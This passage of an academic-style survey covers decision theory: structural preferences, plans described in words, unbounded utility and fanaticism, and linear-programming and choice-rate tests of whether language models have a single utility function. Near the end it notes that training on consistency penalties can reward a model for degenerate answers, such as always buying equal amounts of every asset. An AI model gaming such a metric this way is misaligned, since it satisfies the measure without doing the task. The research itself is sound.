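Siniscalchi proves that a preference satisfying eight axioms has a single utility function over outcomes, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and a single belief for each observable event. Among the preferences that satisfy the axioms and share this utility and these beliefs, the structural preference ranks the fewest pairs of acts. A further continuity axiom excludes every preference in this group except the structural one.

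These preferences are neither complete nor continuous in the usual sense. Suppose success with either technology would earn the same profit. If the firm thinks at most one of them will work, its beliefs don't determine which success is less remote, so it can't rank the two lines of research. Now suppose it thinks that fuel cells would work in half the cases where batteries do, and that batteries would work in every case where fuel cells do. Both successes still have zero probability at the outset, but success with batteries is twice as likely as success with fuel cells, so the firm prefers to research batteries.

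The two main alternatives are lexicographic theories and Roger Myerson's 1986 theory. Lexicographic theories use further probability distributions to break ties left by the first. They give a complete ranking by settling comparisons that the conditional beliefs may leave open. Myerson's theory takes the agent's preferences after every possible event as given. Siniscalchi objects that nobody can observe what a person would choose after each of two mutually exclusive events. This objection seems weaker for a language model, because a researcher can start two fresh conversations and let a different event happen in each. Even then, the researcher would not know whether the model would have planned at the outset to do what it does after the surprise.

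Comparing announced plans with actual moves would show whether players keep to their plans. Siniscalchi (2022) points out in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* that the standard theory of rational play makes assumptions about situations players don't expect to reach, and that their moves in the situations they do reach can't test those assumptions. In Siniscalchi's proposed experiment, players announce a strategy at the start and earn a reward if they follow it. Side bets offered at the same time elicit their beliefs for every later situation, including the ones they never reach. Reinhard Selten's older strategy method commits players to their strategies, so it can't reveal whether they would have kept to them.

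### Plans written as instructions

Language models receive and state plans as text. In *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) extend their theory of acts described in words to plans with any finite number of steps. A plan can make a statement true, do nothing, follow one of two plans depending on a test, or carry out one plan and then another. One of their examples is ringing a doorbell once, or ringing it and then ringing again if nobody replies. "Decide later" is not a plan in this language, because it doesn't specify what to do at the next step.

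They prove that an agent chooses as if she maximized expected utility if she can rank all such plans, ranks them transitively and satisfies a cancellation axiom. The proof constructs the states, probabilities, utilities and the rule for completing descriptions, as in the one-step theory.

The cancellation axiom needs a new form because a complete description of the present no longer determines the result of every test. For example, whether a light is on now does not determine whether someone will answer the door after the first ring. The axiom therefore compares each plan's first step together with everything the plan prescribes afterwards. Otherwise it works as in the previous section's umbrella example. The axiom also makes the agent indifferent between plans that differ only in logically equivalent wording. A model violates it if its ranking of plans changes when a researcher replaces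 "the shop is open" with "it is not the case that the shop is not open".

For every situation a plan might lead to, each state in the proof must specify which situation would come next under each possible instruction. With two basic statements, there are four complete descriptions of the world and 24 ways to order them from closest to furthest. One-step plans need 4 × 24 = 96 combinations of a starting description and an ordering. Two-step plans also need an ordering at each of the four possible next situations, which gives 4 × 24⁵, or nearly 32 million, combinations. Each state also records where a plan has led and where it would have led from situations it never reached.

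The proof gives all these combinations the same probability, whatever the agent thinks is likely, and adjusts the utilities until they reproduce her choices. If she expects nobody to be at home, that expectation affects only the utilities. As in the one-step theory, the utilities can also depend on an outcome's history, which here includes where the plan would have led. The theorem therefore shows that the choices are coherent, but not what the agent believes or which results she wants.

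Bjorndahl and Halpern concede that cancellation is powerful but not very intuitive, and they hope to break it into simpler conditions. Their theorem also covers only plans that end, so it leaves out instructions of the form "do this until that happens". For example, someone told to ring a doorbell until the door opens may never stop.

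## Infinitely many states and unbounded utilities

Someone who rings a doorbell until the door opens faces infinitely many states, because the door might open after one ring, after two, and so on, or never. Having infinitely many states is not a problem by itself. If every number in her utility table is between 0 and 10, their average is also between 0 and 10, whatever she believes.

A list of states with no fixed end differs from an infinite list because each prompt still contains finitely many states, even though a researcher can always add another, as with the gales. Utilities can be unbounded only if the list is infinite or has no fixed end, because a finite table always has a largest and a smallest entry. For example, if each ring lowers her utility by 1, ringing until somebody answers can lower it without limit.

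### Why differences must be bounded

Suppose there are infinitely many states, and the agent ranks acts at every countably additive belief. Countable additivity means that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of separate states occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Let d(s) = u(a,s) − u(b,s) be the advantage of act a over act b in state s. If the average of d must be finite at every such belief, then d must be bounded, meaning that |d(s)| never exceeds some fixed number M.

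To see why, suppose there is no such number. Then d is unbounded in at least one direction, say in favor of a. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, we can pick a different state in which d exceeds 2^k, and give it probability 2^−k. These probabilities add to 1. Each state contributes more than 2^−k × 2^k = 1 to the average, so the average is infinite.

The agent could treat an infinite advantage as a preference for a. If b is better in some state, however, this breaks the continuity condition from the finite case. When she is certain of that state, she prefers b, but mixing in any positive share of a belief under which a's advantage is infinite makes her switch to a. If d is unbounded in both directions, its positive and negative parts both have infinite averages under some beliefs, so the overall average is undefined.

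Only the difference between any two acts has to be bounded across states. Suppose a is worth n and b is worth n + 1 in state n. Both utilities grow without limit, but b is always worth 1 more than a. Since each column can have its own zero, we can subtract n from column n, which leaves 0 for a and 1 for b. With finitely many acts, subtracting one act's row from every row leaves a table whose entries all fall within a single bound. With infinitely many acts, the difference between each pair can be bounded even though no single bound covers every pair. For example, act k might be worth k more than act 0 in every state.

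### When a vanishing probability decides

We can keep unbounded utilities if every belief gives positive probability to only finitely many states, because every average is then a finite sum. This condition also suits a list of states with no fixed end. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theorem about choices among lotteries do not imply that an agent maximizes expected utility when a lottery has infinitely many outcomes.

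But preferences can now jump. Let d be −1 in state 0 and n² in state n, and consider a belief that gives state n a probability of 1/n and state 0 the rest. The average advantage of a is

(1/n) × n² − (1 − 1/n) = n − 1 + 1/n,

which is 9.1 when n is 10 and 99.01 when n is 100. As n grows, the belief approaches certainty of state 0, where the agent prefers b. Yet she prefers a at every n, by an ever larger margin.

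The Archimedean condition does not exclude this, because it compares only two beliefs at a time. Her preference switches at a definite point between certainty of state 0 and any one of these beliefs. Her preferences violate the stronger requirement that a strict preference survive every sufficiently small change of belief. With finitely many states, a utility table always meets both requirements.

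Therefore, no probability is small enough for this agent to ignore. A one-in-a-million chance of state 2,000 gives option *a* an advantage of about 3. If the differences could not exceed M, a chance below 1/(M + 1) could never outweigh a loss of 1 in state 0.

Philosophers call a general form of this pattern fanaticism. Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* defines it as the view that any good outcome is less valuable than some tiny chance of a vastly better one, and that any bad outcome is preferable to some tiny risk of a catastrophe.

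Robert Aumann used this consequence to argue for bounded utility, according to *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*. If utilities had no upper limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, there would be a prize so good that the agent would trade a long and happy life for a gamble with that chance of the prize and immediate death otherwise. The argument doesn't exclude infinite utilities, though, because a long and happy life could itself have an infinite utility that nothing exceeds.

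In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) distrust such intuitions because people are bad at judging large quantities. They cite an experiment in which people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000. Bounded utility also has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose the worst outcome is worth 0, the upper limit is 1, and an agent already has something worth 0.6. She will refuse to stake it on a fair coin toss that leaves her with the worst outcome if she loses, however good the prize for winning.

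### The bound in Savage's theory

Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, although he did not foresee this. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, credits the discovery to Fishburn and Savage, and says Kenneth Arrow found the same result for a similar system. The proof depends on Savage's seventh postulate, which implies that if one act is better than every outcome another act could produce, the first act is at least as good as the second.

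If utility has no upper limit, there is an act f that gives an outcome worth more than 2 with probability 1/2, an outcome worth more than 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. This is a version of the St. Petersburg gamble, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. For any outcome you choose, a long enough initial part of f is already worth more than that outcome, so f is better than every outcome.

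Now let g be the same as f, except that it gives a better outcome in the case with probability 1/2. Like f, g is better than every outcome. Each act is therefore better than every outcome of the other, so by the seventh postulate they must be equally good. But g gives a better outcome than f in one case and the same outcome in all the others, so g must be better, which is a contradiction.

This proof works only if the agent has to rank f and g. Savage asked for a ranking of every act, including those with infinite expected utility, and Wakker considers this requirement the main fault in the axioms. He relaxes it and keeps Savage's other postulates. His version allows unbounded utilities and covers, for example, acts whose utilities are normally distributed. Gaifman and Liu go further and rank only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. They no longer need the seventh postulate, and they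 argue that the excluded cases are theoretical and that a model of human decisions doesn't need them.

### Restricting the beliefs

Similar restrictions can apply to beliefs. In *Unbounded Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1975) considers a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. His axioms hold exactly when some utility function has a finite average under every distribution in the set and these averages rank the distributions correctly. The set can include distributions spread over infinitely many outcomes, and the utility function can still be unbounded.

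When a is better by n² in state n, such a set can include a belief with probabilities proportional to 1/2ⁿ but not one with probabilities proportional to 1/n³. Under the second belief, a's average advantage would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

This restriction makes the averages finite but does not prevent the jump, because each of the beliefs that caused it involves only two states. To prevent it, we could limit the probability of state n to at most 1/2ⁿ. State 10 could then add at most 0.1 to the advantage of a, and all later states together at most 0.14. But this limit would exclude some questions a researcher could ask, since a prompt can state a larger probability.

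There is also a risk of circularity, because telling which averages are finite requires knowing the utilities. Wakker avoids this with a condition on preferences called truncation-continuity. It expresses the fact that if an act has a finite average, cutting off its extreme outcomes far enough out changes the average as little as one likes. *Utility need not be bounded* describes another revision of Savage's axioms that does not mention utility. The revised axioms admit the St. Petersburg gamble but exclude a version with an undefined average, in which every other payout is a loss.

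### Lin's two tickets

Russell and Isaacs use a story to argue that unbounded utilities lead to bad choices. Lin values each extra dollar equally and owns a ticket, A, for a St. Petersburg gamble. Someone in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket B, for a separate gamble of the same kind, and to add 100 dollars. The trip costs only 50 dollars, so Lin goes. There she learns that B pays 16 dollars. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so she could have stayed at home and saved the fare.

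Lin violates an infinite version of the combination condition. She prefers A at every belief that settles what B pays, and B at every belief that settles what A pays. Her belief before the trip is a mixture of infinitely many beliefs of the first kind and also of infinitely many of the second, so the condition would require her to prefer each ticket to the other. Russell and Isaacs call the corresponding rule for acts the Countable Sure Thing Principle. An agent with a bounded utility table always satisfies the infinite condition, because her average utility at an infinite mixture of beliefs is the same mixture of her average utilities at those beliefs.

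Some philosophers hold that rationality places no constraints on how choices at different times fit together. On this view, each of Lin's choices is rational even though together they cost her 50 dollars. Russell and Isaacs reply that the view also undermines the parallel argument for the ordinary sure-thing principle, which covers finitely many cases. This seems right, but someone who holds the view and accepts the finite principle for other reasons, such as its mathematical convenience, can still reject the argument based on Lin's choices.

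The infinite principle doesn't require utilities to be bounded real numbers if the agent gives up continuity. Russell and Isaacs's example is Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always prefers the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. She avoids Lin's trouble, but no real-valued utility function represents her preferences, since she prefers even a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium to a guaranteed trip to the park.

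The principle does exclude an infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a common baseline. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, represents preferences like Maggie's by sequences of bounded numbers, in which a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are equal.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead keeps unbounded utilities and assigns the St. Petersburg gamble an infinite value, log₂ ω, where ω is an infinite number in an enlarged number system. A 50 percent chance of playing the gamble has half that value, so the theory can distinguish prospects whose ordinary averages are all infinite. It also violates continuity. Russell and Isaacs object that no value of any kind can be right for Lin, because an outcome certain to be worth log₂ ω would be better than every finite payout, and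 so better than the gamble, which always pays a finite amount.

### Valuing events without underlying states

Bounded utilities can also cause problems. Suppose pressing a button at least once is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. Abram Demski uses this example in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* to argue against what he calls "reductive utility". On that view, a state is a complete physical description of the world, and a computer program must be able to compute the state's utility to any desired accuracy. But if the button is never pressed, a program reading the record day by day can never determine whether the utility is 10 or −10, because a press could still come later.

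Demski prefers a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "the button is pressed tomorrow". Any event might be divisible into more detailed ones, so there need be no complete states at all. The utilities of events only have to fit together. For any events E and F,

P(E) U(E) = P(E and F) U(E and F) + P(E and not F) U(E and not F).

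Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the first press will be on day one, 20 percent on day two, 10 percent on day three and so on, halving each day, which leaves a 20 percent chance that there is never a press. Her situation is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After one day without a press it is worth about 3.3, after two days 0, and after three days about −3.3. She can calculate these values without evaluating an infinite history. Since pressing the button now is worth 10, she should press it immediately.

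A review that accompanies Demski's post objects that this works only because the chance of never pressing is given. Suppose instead that a machine picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. A program can compute the chance of a press on each day, but not the chance that the machine ever presses the button. The value of the situation is then uncomputable, even without states. The reviewer also doubts that agents need uncomputable utilities.

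There may also be no best plan. If pressing a button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, pressing it a day later is always worth more, but never pressing it is the worst outcome. Demski accepts that an agent that benefits from waiting could put off pressing the button forever while believing it will eventually press it, and he considers this an alignment problem.

His other reason for abandoning states is that an agent may care about beauty or consciousness without knowing how physics produces them. The reviewer agrees that this is a real problem, but objects that a solution must also specify the language used to describe events and how the agent revises the utilities of those events. A utility function could also be defined on people and tables instead of particles.

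According to *Utility need not be bounded*, most axiom systems imply that utility is bounded, but the Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not. The theory has a different drawback when utilities are bounded, because two agents with different beliefs and values can then have the same preferences. Suppose one agent thinks a button is 50 percent likely to be pressed, and values a press at 10 and no press at −10. Another thinks a press is 75 percent likely, and values the two outcomes at 6.67 and −20. If they agree on the relative probabilities of the days on which a press might happen, they rank all events about the button in the same order. This is an instance of the problem Nesov raised about separating beliefs from values.

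### Why choices can't reveal a bound

Suppose an unbounded table fits a finite number of choices between a and b, and each prompt gave positive probability to only finitely many states. Then only finitely many entries affect the fit, and replacing the rest with zeros gives a bounded table that fits equally well. Conversely, a bounded table can be made unbounded without changing the fit by putting ever larger numbers in the columns for states that the prompts never mentioned.

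A prompt can also describe infinitely many states at once, for example by telling the model that someone will toss a coin until it lands heads. We still can't tell from strict preferences at the tested beliefs whether the table is bounded. If an unbounded table gives those preferences, capping the differences at a high enough level leaves them all unchanged. Conversely, one can make a bounded table unbounded by adding ever larger numbers in states so improbable that the averages hardly change.

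A model's choices can still show that a particular state matters a great deal. Suppose b is better than a by 1 in state 0, and the model prefers a when state 500 has a one-in-a-million chance and state 0 has the remaining probability. If a table fits the model's choices, a must be better than b by more than 999,999 in state 500. A researcher can measure in this way how heavily the model weighs a disaster named in the prompt, but this sets no limit on the weight of a disaster that has not appeared in any prompt.

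## Testing for a single utility with finitely many noisy choices

An experiment produces a finite list of choices, such as "a over b at 30 percent", rather than a complete family of rankings, and a language model may answer the same question differently the next time. *A Revealed Preference Theory for Expected Utility* (Green and Osband, 1991) studies choices from a fixed set of acts as the probabilities change. A researcher can collect this kind of data by varying the probabilities in a prompt, then use a computer to search for a utility table that fits them.

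### One inequality for each choice

Suppose for now that the model acts on the stated probabilities and always gives the same answer to the same question. If it chooses x over y at belief p, any table that fits must satisfy

Σ p(s) [u(x,s) − u(y,s)] > 0.

The prompt supplies the probabilities, so this is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities, and fifty choices give fifty inequalities. If some table satisfies them all, we can scale it up until every left-hand side is at least 1, so we can replace "> 0" with "≥ 1". (With "≥ 0", a table of zeros would fit any choices.) Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, then either finds a table or shows that none exists.

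If there is none, there is also a simple proof of it. Suppose the model chooses a over b when the chance of an event is 30 or 70 percent, but b over a at 50 percent. Let d₁ be the advantage of a over b if the event happens, and d₂ the advantage if it doesn't. The three choices require

- 0.3d₁ + 0.7d₂ > 0
- 0.7d₁ + 0.3d₂ > 0
- −0.5d₁ − 0.5d₂ > 0

Multiplying these inequalities by 1, 1 and 2 and adding them cancels both unknowns and leaves 0 > 0, so no table fits. In general, a set of non-negative weights, not all zero, that makes every term cancel is a certificate of failure. There is always either a table that fits or a certificate, but never both.

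Anyone can check a certificate by addition, without trusting the program that found it. In *Tractable Falsifiability*, Gradwohl and Shmaya (2013) propose a similar requirement for theories in general, that whenever an observation contradicts a theory, there should be a short proof of the contradiction. They give examples of economic theories that observations can refute, but not always with a short proof.

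Certificates can also be small. Since each column has an arbitrary zero, we can fill one act's row with zeros, which leaves (acts − 1) × states unknowns. A certificate needs at most one more choice than there are unknowns. That means at most three choices for two acts and two states, as in the example above, and at most seven for four acts and two states, as in Beth's case. But a certificate doesn't show which choice was mistaken. In the example, dropping any one of the three choices removes the contradiction.

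We can use the same program to find what the choices imply about a new question. We add each possible answer in turn and check whether any table still fits all the choices. If a table fits with only one of the answers, every table that fits the old choices predicts that answer.

### How often random answers pass

The overall scale of a table is arbitrary too, so its number of free parameters is

(acts − 1) × states − 1.

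For three acts and four states, this number is seven. Suppose a researcher asks the model eight questions, comparing act a with b and act b with c at each of four beliefs. If none of the four beliefs is a weighted combination of the others, every possible set of answers fits some utility table.

*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) describes this problem as a conflict between a theorist and a sceptical editor. The theorist can't tamper with the answers, but can choose questions for which every possible set of answers fits the theory. The largest number of questions for which this is possible is the theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. For expected utility with known payoffs and unknown beliefs, the case the paper studies, this dimension equals the number of states. When the beliefs are known and the utilities are not, the same reasoning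 gives (acts − 1) × states. With three acts and four states, a test of eight questions may be consistent with the theory however it is answered, but any test of nine questions has some set of answers that contradicts it.

Their result for the worst-case rule is much less favorable. With three or more states, there are questionnaires of every length for which any answers would fit the rule. Someone whose table has failed could therefore always explain the answers to those questionnaires by switching to the worst-case rule and freely choosing the set of distributions. To keep the rule testable, one has to restrict the set in advance, for example by limiting how many corners it can have.

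A test that a model could fail may still be easy to pass by chance. With two acts and two states, a utility table fits the answers if they switch at most once as the probability of one state rises. For N beliefs, 2N of the 2^N patterns of answers meet this condition. Answers chosen by coin toss would therefore pass 75 percent of the time with three beliefs, but only about 2 percent with ten.

For more states, Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, use a formula that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. With N questions and d unknowns, the number of patterns that some table fits is

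C(N,d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose i), for i from 0 to d − 1.

It assumes that no d of the questions are redundant, in the sense that one inequality's left-hand side is a combination of the others'. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one question at a time. A pattern of earlier answers that leaves the new question open gives rise to two new patterns, and one that settles it gives rise to one. This yields C(N + 1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d − 1). The percentages of coin-tossers who pass are as follows:

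| Questions | Two acts, two states | Two acts, four states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 31% | 94% |
| 10 | 2% | 25% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

Thomas Cover noted in a 1964 report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, that random answers pass exactly half the time when there are twice as many questions as unknowns. With three or more acts, the formula gives only an upper limit on the pass rate, because questions about a single pair of acts involve only some of the unknowns. In practice, one can estimate the rate by generating thousands of sets of random answers to the actual questionnaire and running the linear program on each.

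A model that does better than a coin may still be ignoring the probabilities. One that always picks a, for example, will pass every time, because its choices fit a table in which a is better in both states. The questions also have to cover the beliefs at which a violation would show up. Ann and Beth differ only in how they choose between a and d when the chance of state 1 is between 45 and 50 percent, so a test with no question in that range can't distinguish them.

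### What choice rates reveal

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce a on one run and b on the next. A single reversal may then be an accident. A common way to model this makes the chance of choosing x over y depend on the difference in expected utility, D(x,y), and on a noise level τ:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D(x,y)/τ)).

The log-odds of choosing x over y are the natural logarithm of the ratio of x's probability to y's, which equals D(x,y)/τ under this logistic rule. At log-odds of 0, the model chooses x half the time. It chooses x about 73 percent of the time at log-odds of 1, about 88 percent at 2, and about 98 percent at 4.

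Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, point out that a language model picks its next token (a word or part of one) by a formula of exactly this form. The model computes a score for each token, and the temperature plays the role of τ. They therefore treat the scores as utilities. But the formula works for any scores, including scores that fit no utility table. Whether a table exists depends on how the scores change with the belief and with the pair of options.

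If a table exists and τ is the same throughout, the log-odds must meet two conditions beyond those on the model's majority choices. First, they must be linear in the belief. Suppose the model chooses a over b in 12, 50 and 73 percent of runs when the chance of the event is 20, 50 and 80 percent. It has one switching point, so a table fits its majority choices, but its log-odds are −2, 0 and 1, which don't lie on a straight line.

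Second, the log-odds have to add up across three acts. If, at some belief, the model chooses a over b and b over c, each in 73 percent of runs, it should choose a over c in 88 percent. If it does so in only 73 percent, its majority choices are still transitive, but the log-odds of a over c are 1 instead of 2. To test this, the researcher needs a separate prompt for each pair, because when a model picks one of three labels in a single prompt, the formula makes the log-odds add up automatically.

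Under these stronger assumptions, choice rates reveal scales that single choices do not determine. The choices of the woman with the split ticket fit two tables equally well. In the first, the ticket is worth 0.5 whichever horse wins. In the second, it is worth 0.9 if horse 1 wins and 0.1 if horse 2 wins. Suppose she is sure horse 1 will win and chooses by the logistic rule with τ = 0.25. Under both tables, she picks the bet on horse 1 over the bet on horse 2 in 98 percent of trials. She picks the bet on horse 1 over the ticket in 88 percent of trials under the first table, but in only 60 percent under the second.

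Measuring log-odds takes many repetitions, especially when one option is nearly always chosen. If the true rate is 88 percent, a hundred runs give the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.3. At 98 percent, the standard error is about 0.7. A hundred identical answers show only that the rate is probably above 97 percent, so they can't distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the scores for the final label depend on that particular reasoning, so the researcher has to count answers over many complete runs instead of using those scores.

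Unequal noise can make choices fail the sum test even when a utility table exists. Suppose τ is twice as large for the choice between a and c, perhaps because their descriptions are harder to compare. The log-odds of a over c are then 1 instead of 2, so the log-odds no longer add up. We can allow for this by giving each pair its own noise level, but then we can no longer tell from the sizes of the log-odds which utility differences are larger. The only remaining evidence is the switching points and whether each pair's log-odds are linear.

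If the noise instead varies with the belief but is equal for all pairs at any one belief, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C still sum to those of A over C, but the log-odds are no longer linear in the belief. An agent whose preferences all get stronger as one state becomes likelier would produce the same choice rates, so we can't tell from those rates whether the noise or the strength of preference varies.

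A bias toward whichever option comes first is easier to deal with. Buchanan and Foster present each pair in both orders. If coming first adds a fixed amount to an option's log-odds, averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes this amount. In their design, the model chooses between two portfolios, each with a stated average return μ and standard deviation σ. They assume that the model values a portfolio at μ − β(μ² + σ²), where β measures aversion to risk. They estimate β as the ratio of two coefficients, so the unknown noise level cancels. The slides don't yet give results.

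### How near is a near miss?

With enough questions, any real set of choices is likely to contain a contradiction, so a researcher needs to measure how far the choices are from fitting a single utility table. The simplest measure is the smallest share of choices that must be discarded for some table to fit the rest. This can be slow to compute, because no known method is fast for every large set of choices. Discarding choices also makes the test easier to pass. With ten beliefs, two acts and two states, 2 percent of answer sets chosen by coin toss fit some table exactly, and 16 percent fit if one answer may be discarded. The share discarded for a model therefore needs to be compared with the share discarded for random answers.

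Counting discarded choices treats a slip near the switching point like a gross error, whereas minimum slack takes the size of each error into account. We set a target that each chosen option beat the alternative by at least 1 unit, then use a linear program to find the utility table with the smallest total shortfall. For the choices at 30, 50 and 70 percent, the smallest total is 2. One table with this total makes a better than b by 1 in both states, so b, chosen at 50 percent, loses by 1 and falls 2 short of the target. A table of zeros, which explains none of the choices, has a total shortfall of 3.

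The unit in that calculation is somewhat artificial. Another approach is to measure how far the model would have to have misread the probabilities. The same three choices fit a table if the model treated 30 percent as slightly more than 40 and 50 percent as slightly less than 40, an error of ten percentage points. If the model had chosen a at 49 percent, b at 50 and a at 70, an error of half a point would be enough, although both cases require discarding one choice. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2018) develops a similar measure for people who buy financial assets, based on the smallest change in beliefs, utilities or prices that would make their purchases consistent with expected utility.

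To test prediction, we can fit a table to some of the choices and see how well it predicts the others. Tables that fit the same choices can still predict different answers to a new question. Cover's approach gives the chance that the earlier answers don't settle a new question, if every pattern of answers that fits a table is equally likely. For two acts and four states, the chance is 45 percent after eight questions, 16 percent after twenty and 8 percent after forty.

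Basu and Echenique give a more general rule. If a theory has dimension V, then to get an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of choices one needs is proportional to

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of questions needed for prediction therefore grows only in proportion to the number of acts or states, and halving the error rate doubles it. This applies when the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. A table fitted at beliefs between 40 and 60 percent has no such guarantee at 5 percent, so it is worth holding back whole ranges of beliefs for testing, as well as random questions. Noise also limits any table's accuracy. If a model picks its preferred option in 88 percent of runs, even a perfect table will mispredict about 12 percent of individual answers.

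### From nearly consistent choices to a nearby utility

Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove that if an agent almost satisfies the axioms, its small inconsistencies can accumulate only up to a limit, so it almost maximizes expected utility. Their first theorem concerns lotteries with known odds. Each lottery is exactly as good as some chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, and we can use that chance as the lottery's utility. If one lottery has utility 0.4 and another 0.8, an equal mixture of the two should have utility 0.6. The theorem allows a difference of less than ε from this value.

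Under this condition, together with continuity and some standard assumptions, there is an expected utility function that differs from the agent's actual utility by less than (k − 1)ε for every lottery with k possible prizes. If ε is 0.02 and there are three prizes, the two differ by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility function can then mispredict a choice only if its values for the two lotteries are within 0.08 of each other. Conversely, if the two utilities are always within ε of each other, the agent satisfies the relaxed condition with 3ε in place of ε. A relaxed version of the more familiar independence axiom gives a weaker bound, which for three prizes is 9ε, or 0.18.

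A well-known violation of expected utility shows how small ε may be. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. But most also preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000, even though the second pair is just the first with both chances divided by four. Chambers and Echenique calculate, from a standard psychological model of such choices, that raising the 25 percent to 27 would be enough to reverse the second preference. They note that this calculation covers only these four lotteries, not everything the model predicts.

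Their theorems depend on a fixed scale, because one could otherwise make the distance between two utility functions as small as one likes by shrinking both. For choices at varying beliefs, the logistic rule can provide the scale. The proof of the first theorem brings in the prizes one at a time and adds an error of less than ε at each step, and the same argument works for log-odds. Suppose the log-odds at any mixture of two beliefs are within ε of the corresponding average, and the sum across any three acts is off by at most η. With k states, a single table then reproduces all the log-odds to within

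η + 2(k − 1)ε.

For four states, with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this is 0.4. If the table predicts that the model chooses a in 73 percent of runs, the true rate is between 65 and 80 percent.

### Penalties for inconsistency

The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using such measures to evaluate and train language models. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) starts from the many theorems in decision theory showing that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if they fit some utility function. A complete check of the axioms therefore captures everything the data can show about that kind of rationality, and it doesn't require humans to label correct answers. Andrews describes three penalties.

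The first penalty applies to stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a 50 percent chance and dry weather a 60 percent chance. At those probabilities, someone can sell it a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains for 25 cents, and a ticket that pays 50 cents if it stays dry for 30 cents. The seller collects 55 cents and pays out 50 whatever the weather, for a profit of 5 cents. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, where the stake is the tickets' total payout, and a linear program can find it. It is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are consistent with each other.

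The second applies to shopping. A model divides a budget among goods at various prices, and a contradiction arises if, for example, it buys basket A when it could afford basket B, then buys B when A would have been cheaper. The critical cost efficiency index measures how much the budgets must shrink to remove all such contradictions. An index of 0.95 means that they disappear if we count an alternative as affordable only when it cost at most 95 percent of what the model spent. The penalty is 1 minus the index. The index can miss a contradiction when an alternative costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this with probability one if the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the prices and income for that choice.

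The third penalty bears most directly on whether the model has a single utility function. The model spends a budget on assets that each pay out in one state. Suppose an asset that pays 1 dollar if it rains costs twice as much as one that pays 1 dollar if it stays dry, and the model buys 50 of the first and 40 of the second. Then the prices swap, and it buys 40 of the first and 50 of the second. A risk-averse buyer would make the first purchase only if they believed rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if they believed it was at most half as likely. So no single belief and risk-averse utility function can explain both purchases.

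To measure the violation, Andrews multiplies the larger payoff in each comparison by a number e and keeps the comparison only if the result still exceeds the smaller payoff. The penalty is 1 − E, where E is the largest e at which the contradictions vanish. In the example, E is 40/50, so the penalty is 0.2. If the model had bought 50 and 10 instead of 50 and 40, the penalty would have been 0.8. Andrews proves that the penalty is zero exactly when the purchases fit one belief and one utility function for money that never favors risk. The penalty also changes smoothly with the amounts bought, as long as they are positive, which helps in training. The index of Echenique and colleagues depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it stays the same as the amounts change and jumps only when their order changes.

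This test infers the belief from the purchases, whereas the linear program for a utility table takes the belief from the prompt. The test also requires a dollar to have the same utility in every state, which a utility table does not. Andrews mentions a version that lets the utility of money depend on the state, as well as tests for agents who use the worst-case rule.

Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a forecaster and an investor should give consistent answers. Within a batch, the same problem should appear in several wordings, and contradictions between them count as violations. The number of questions also matters. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on the shopping index in an earlier study, but Andrews notes that the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

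Andrews acknowledges that training on a penalty of this kind rewards consistency regardless of what the model pursues. It can also reward a model for ignoring the question. For example, a model that always buys equal amounts of every asset has a penalty of zero on the third test whatever the prices, because its purchases never favor one state over another.

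## Stated beliefs and the beliefs a model acts on

To fit a utility table to a model's choices, a researcher needs to know the belief behind each choice. The researcher can state a probability in the prompt, such as a 30 percent chance of rain, or describe the situation and ask the model how likely rain is.

When the prompt states the probability, the researcher can choose the values that best test a table and repeat them as often as necessary. But this design assumes that the model acts on the stated probability. If a prompt puts the chance of snow in Cairo at 60 percent, the model may act on a compromise between that number and what it has learned about Cairo.

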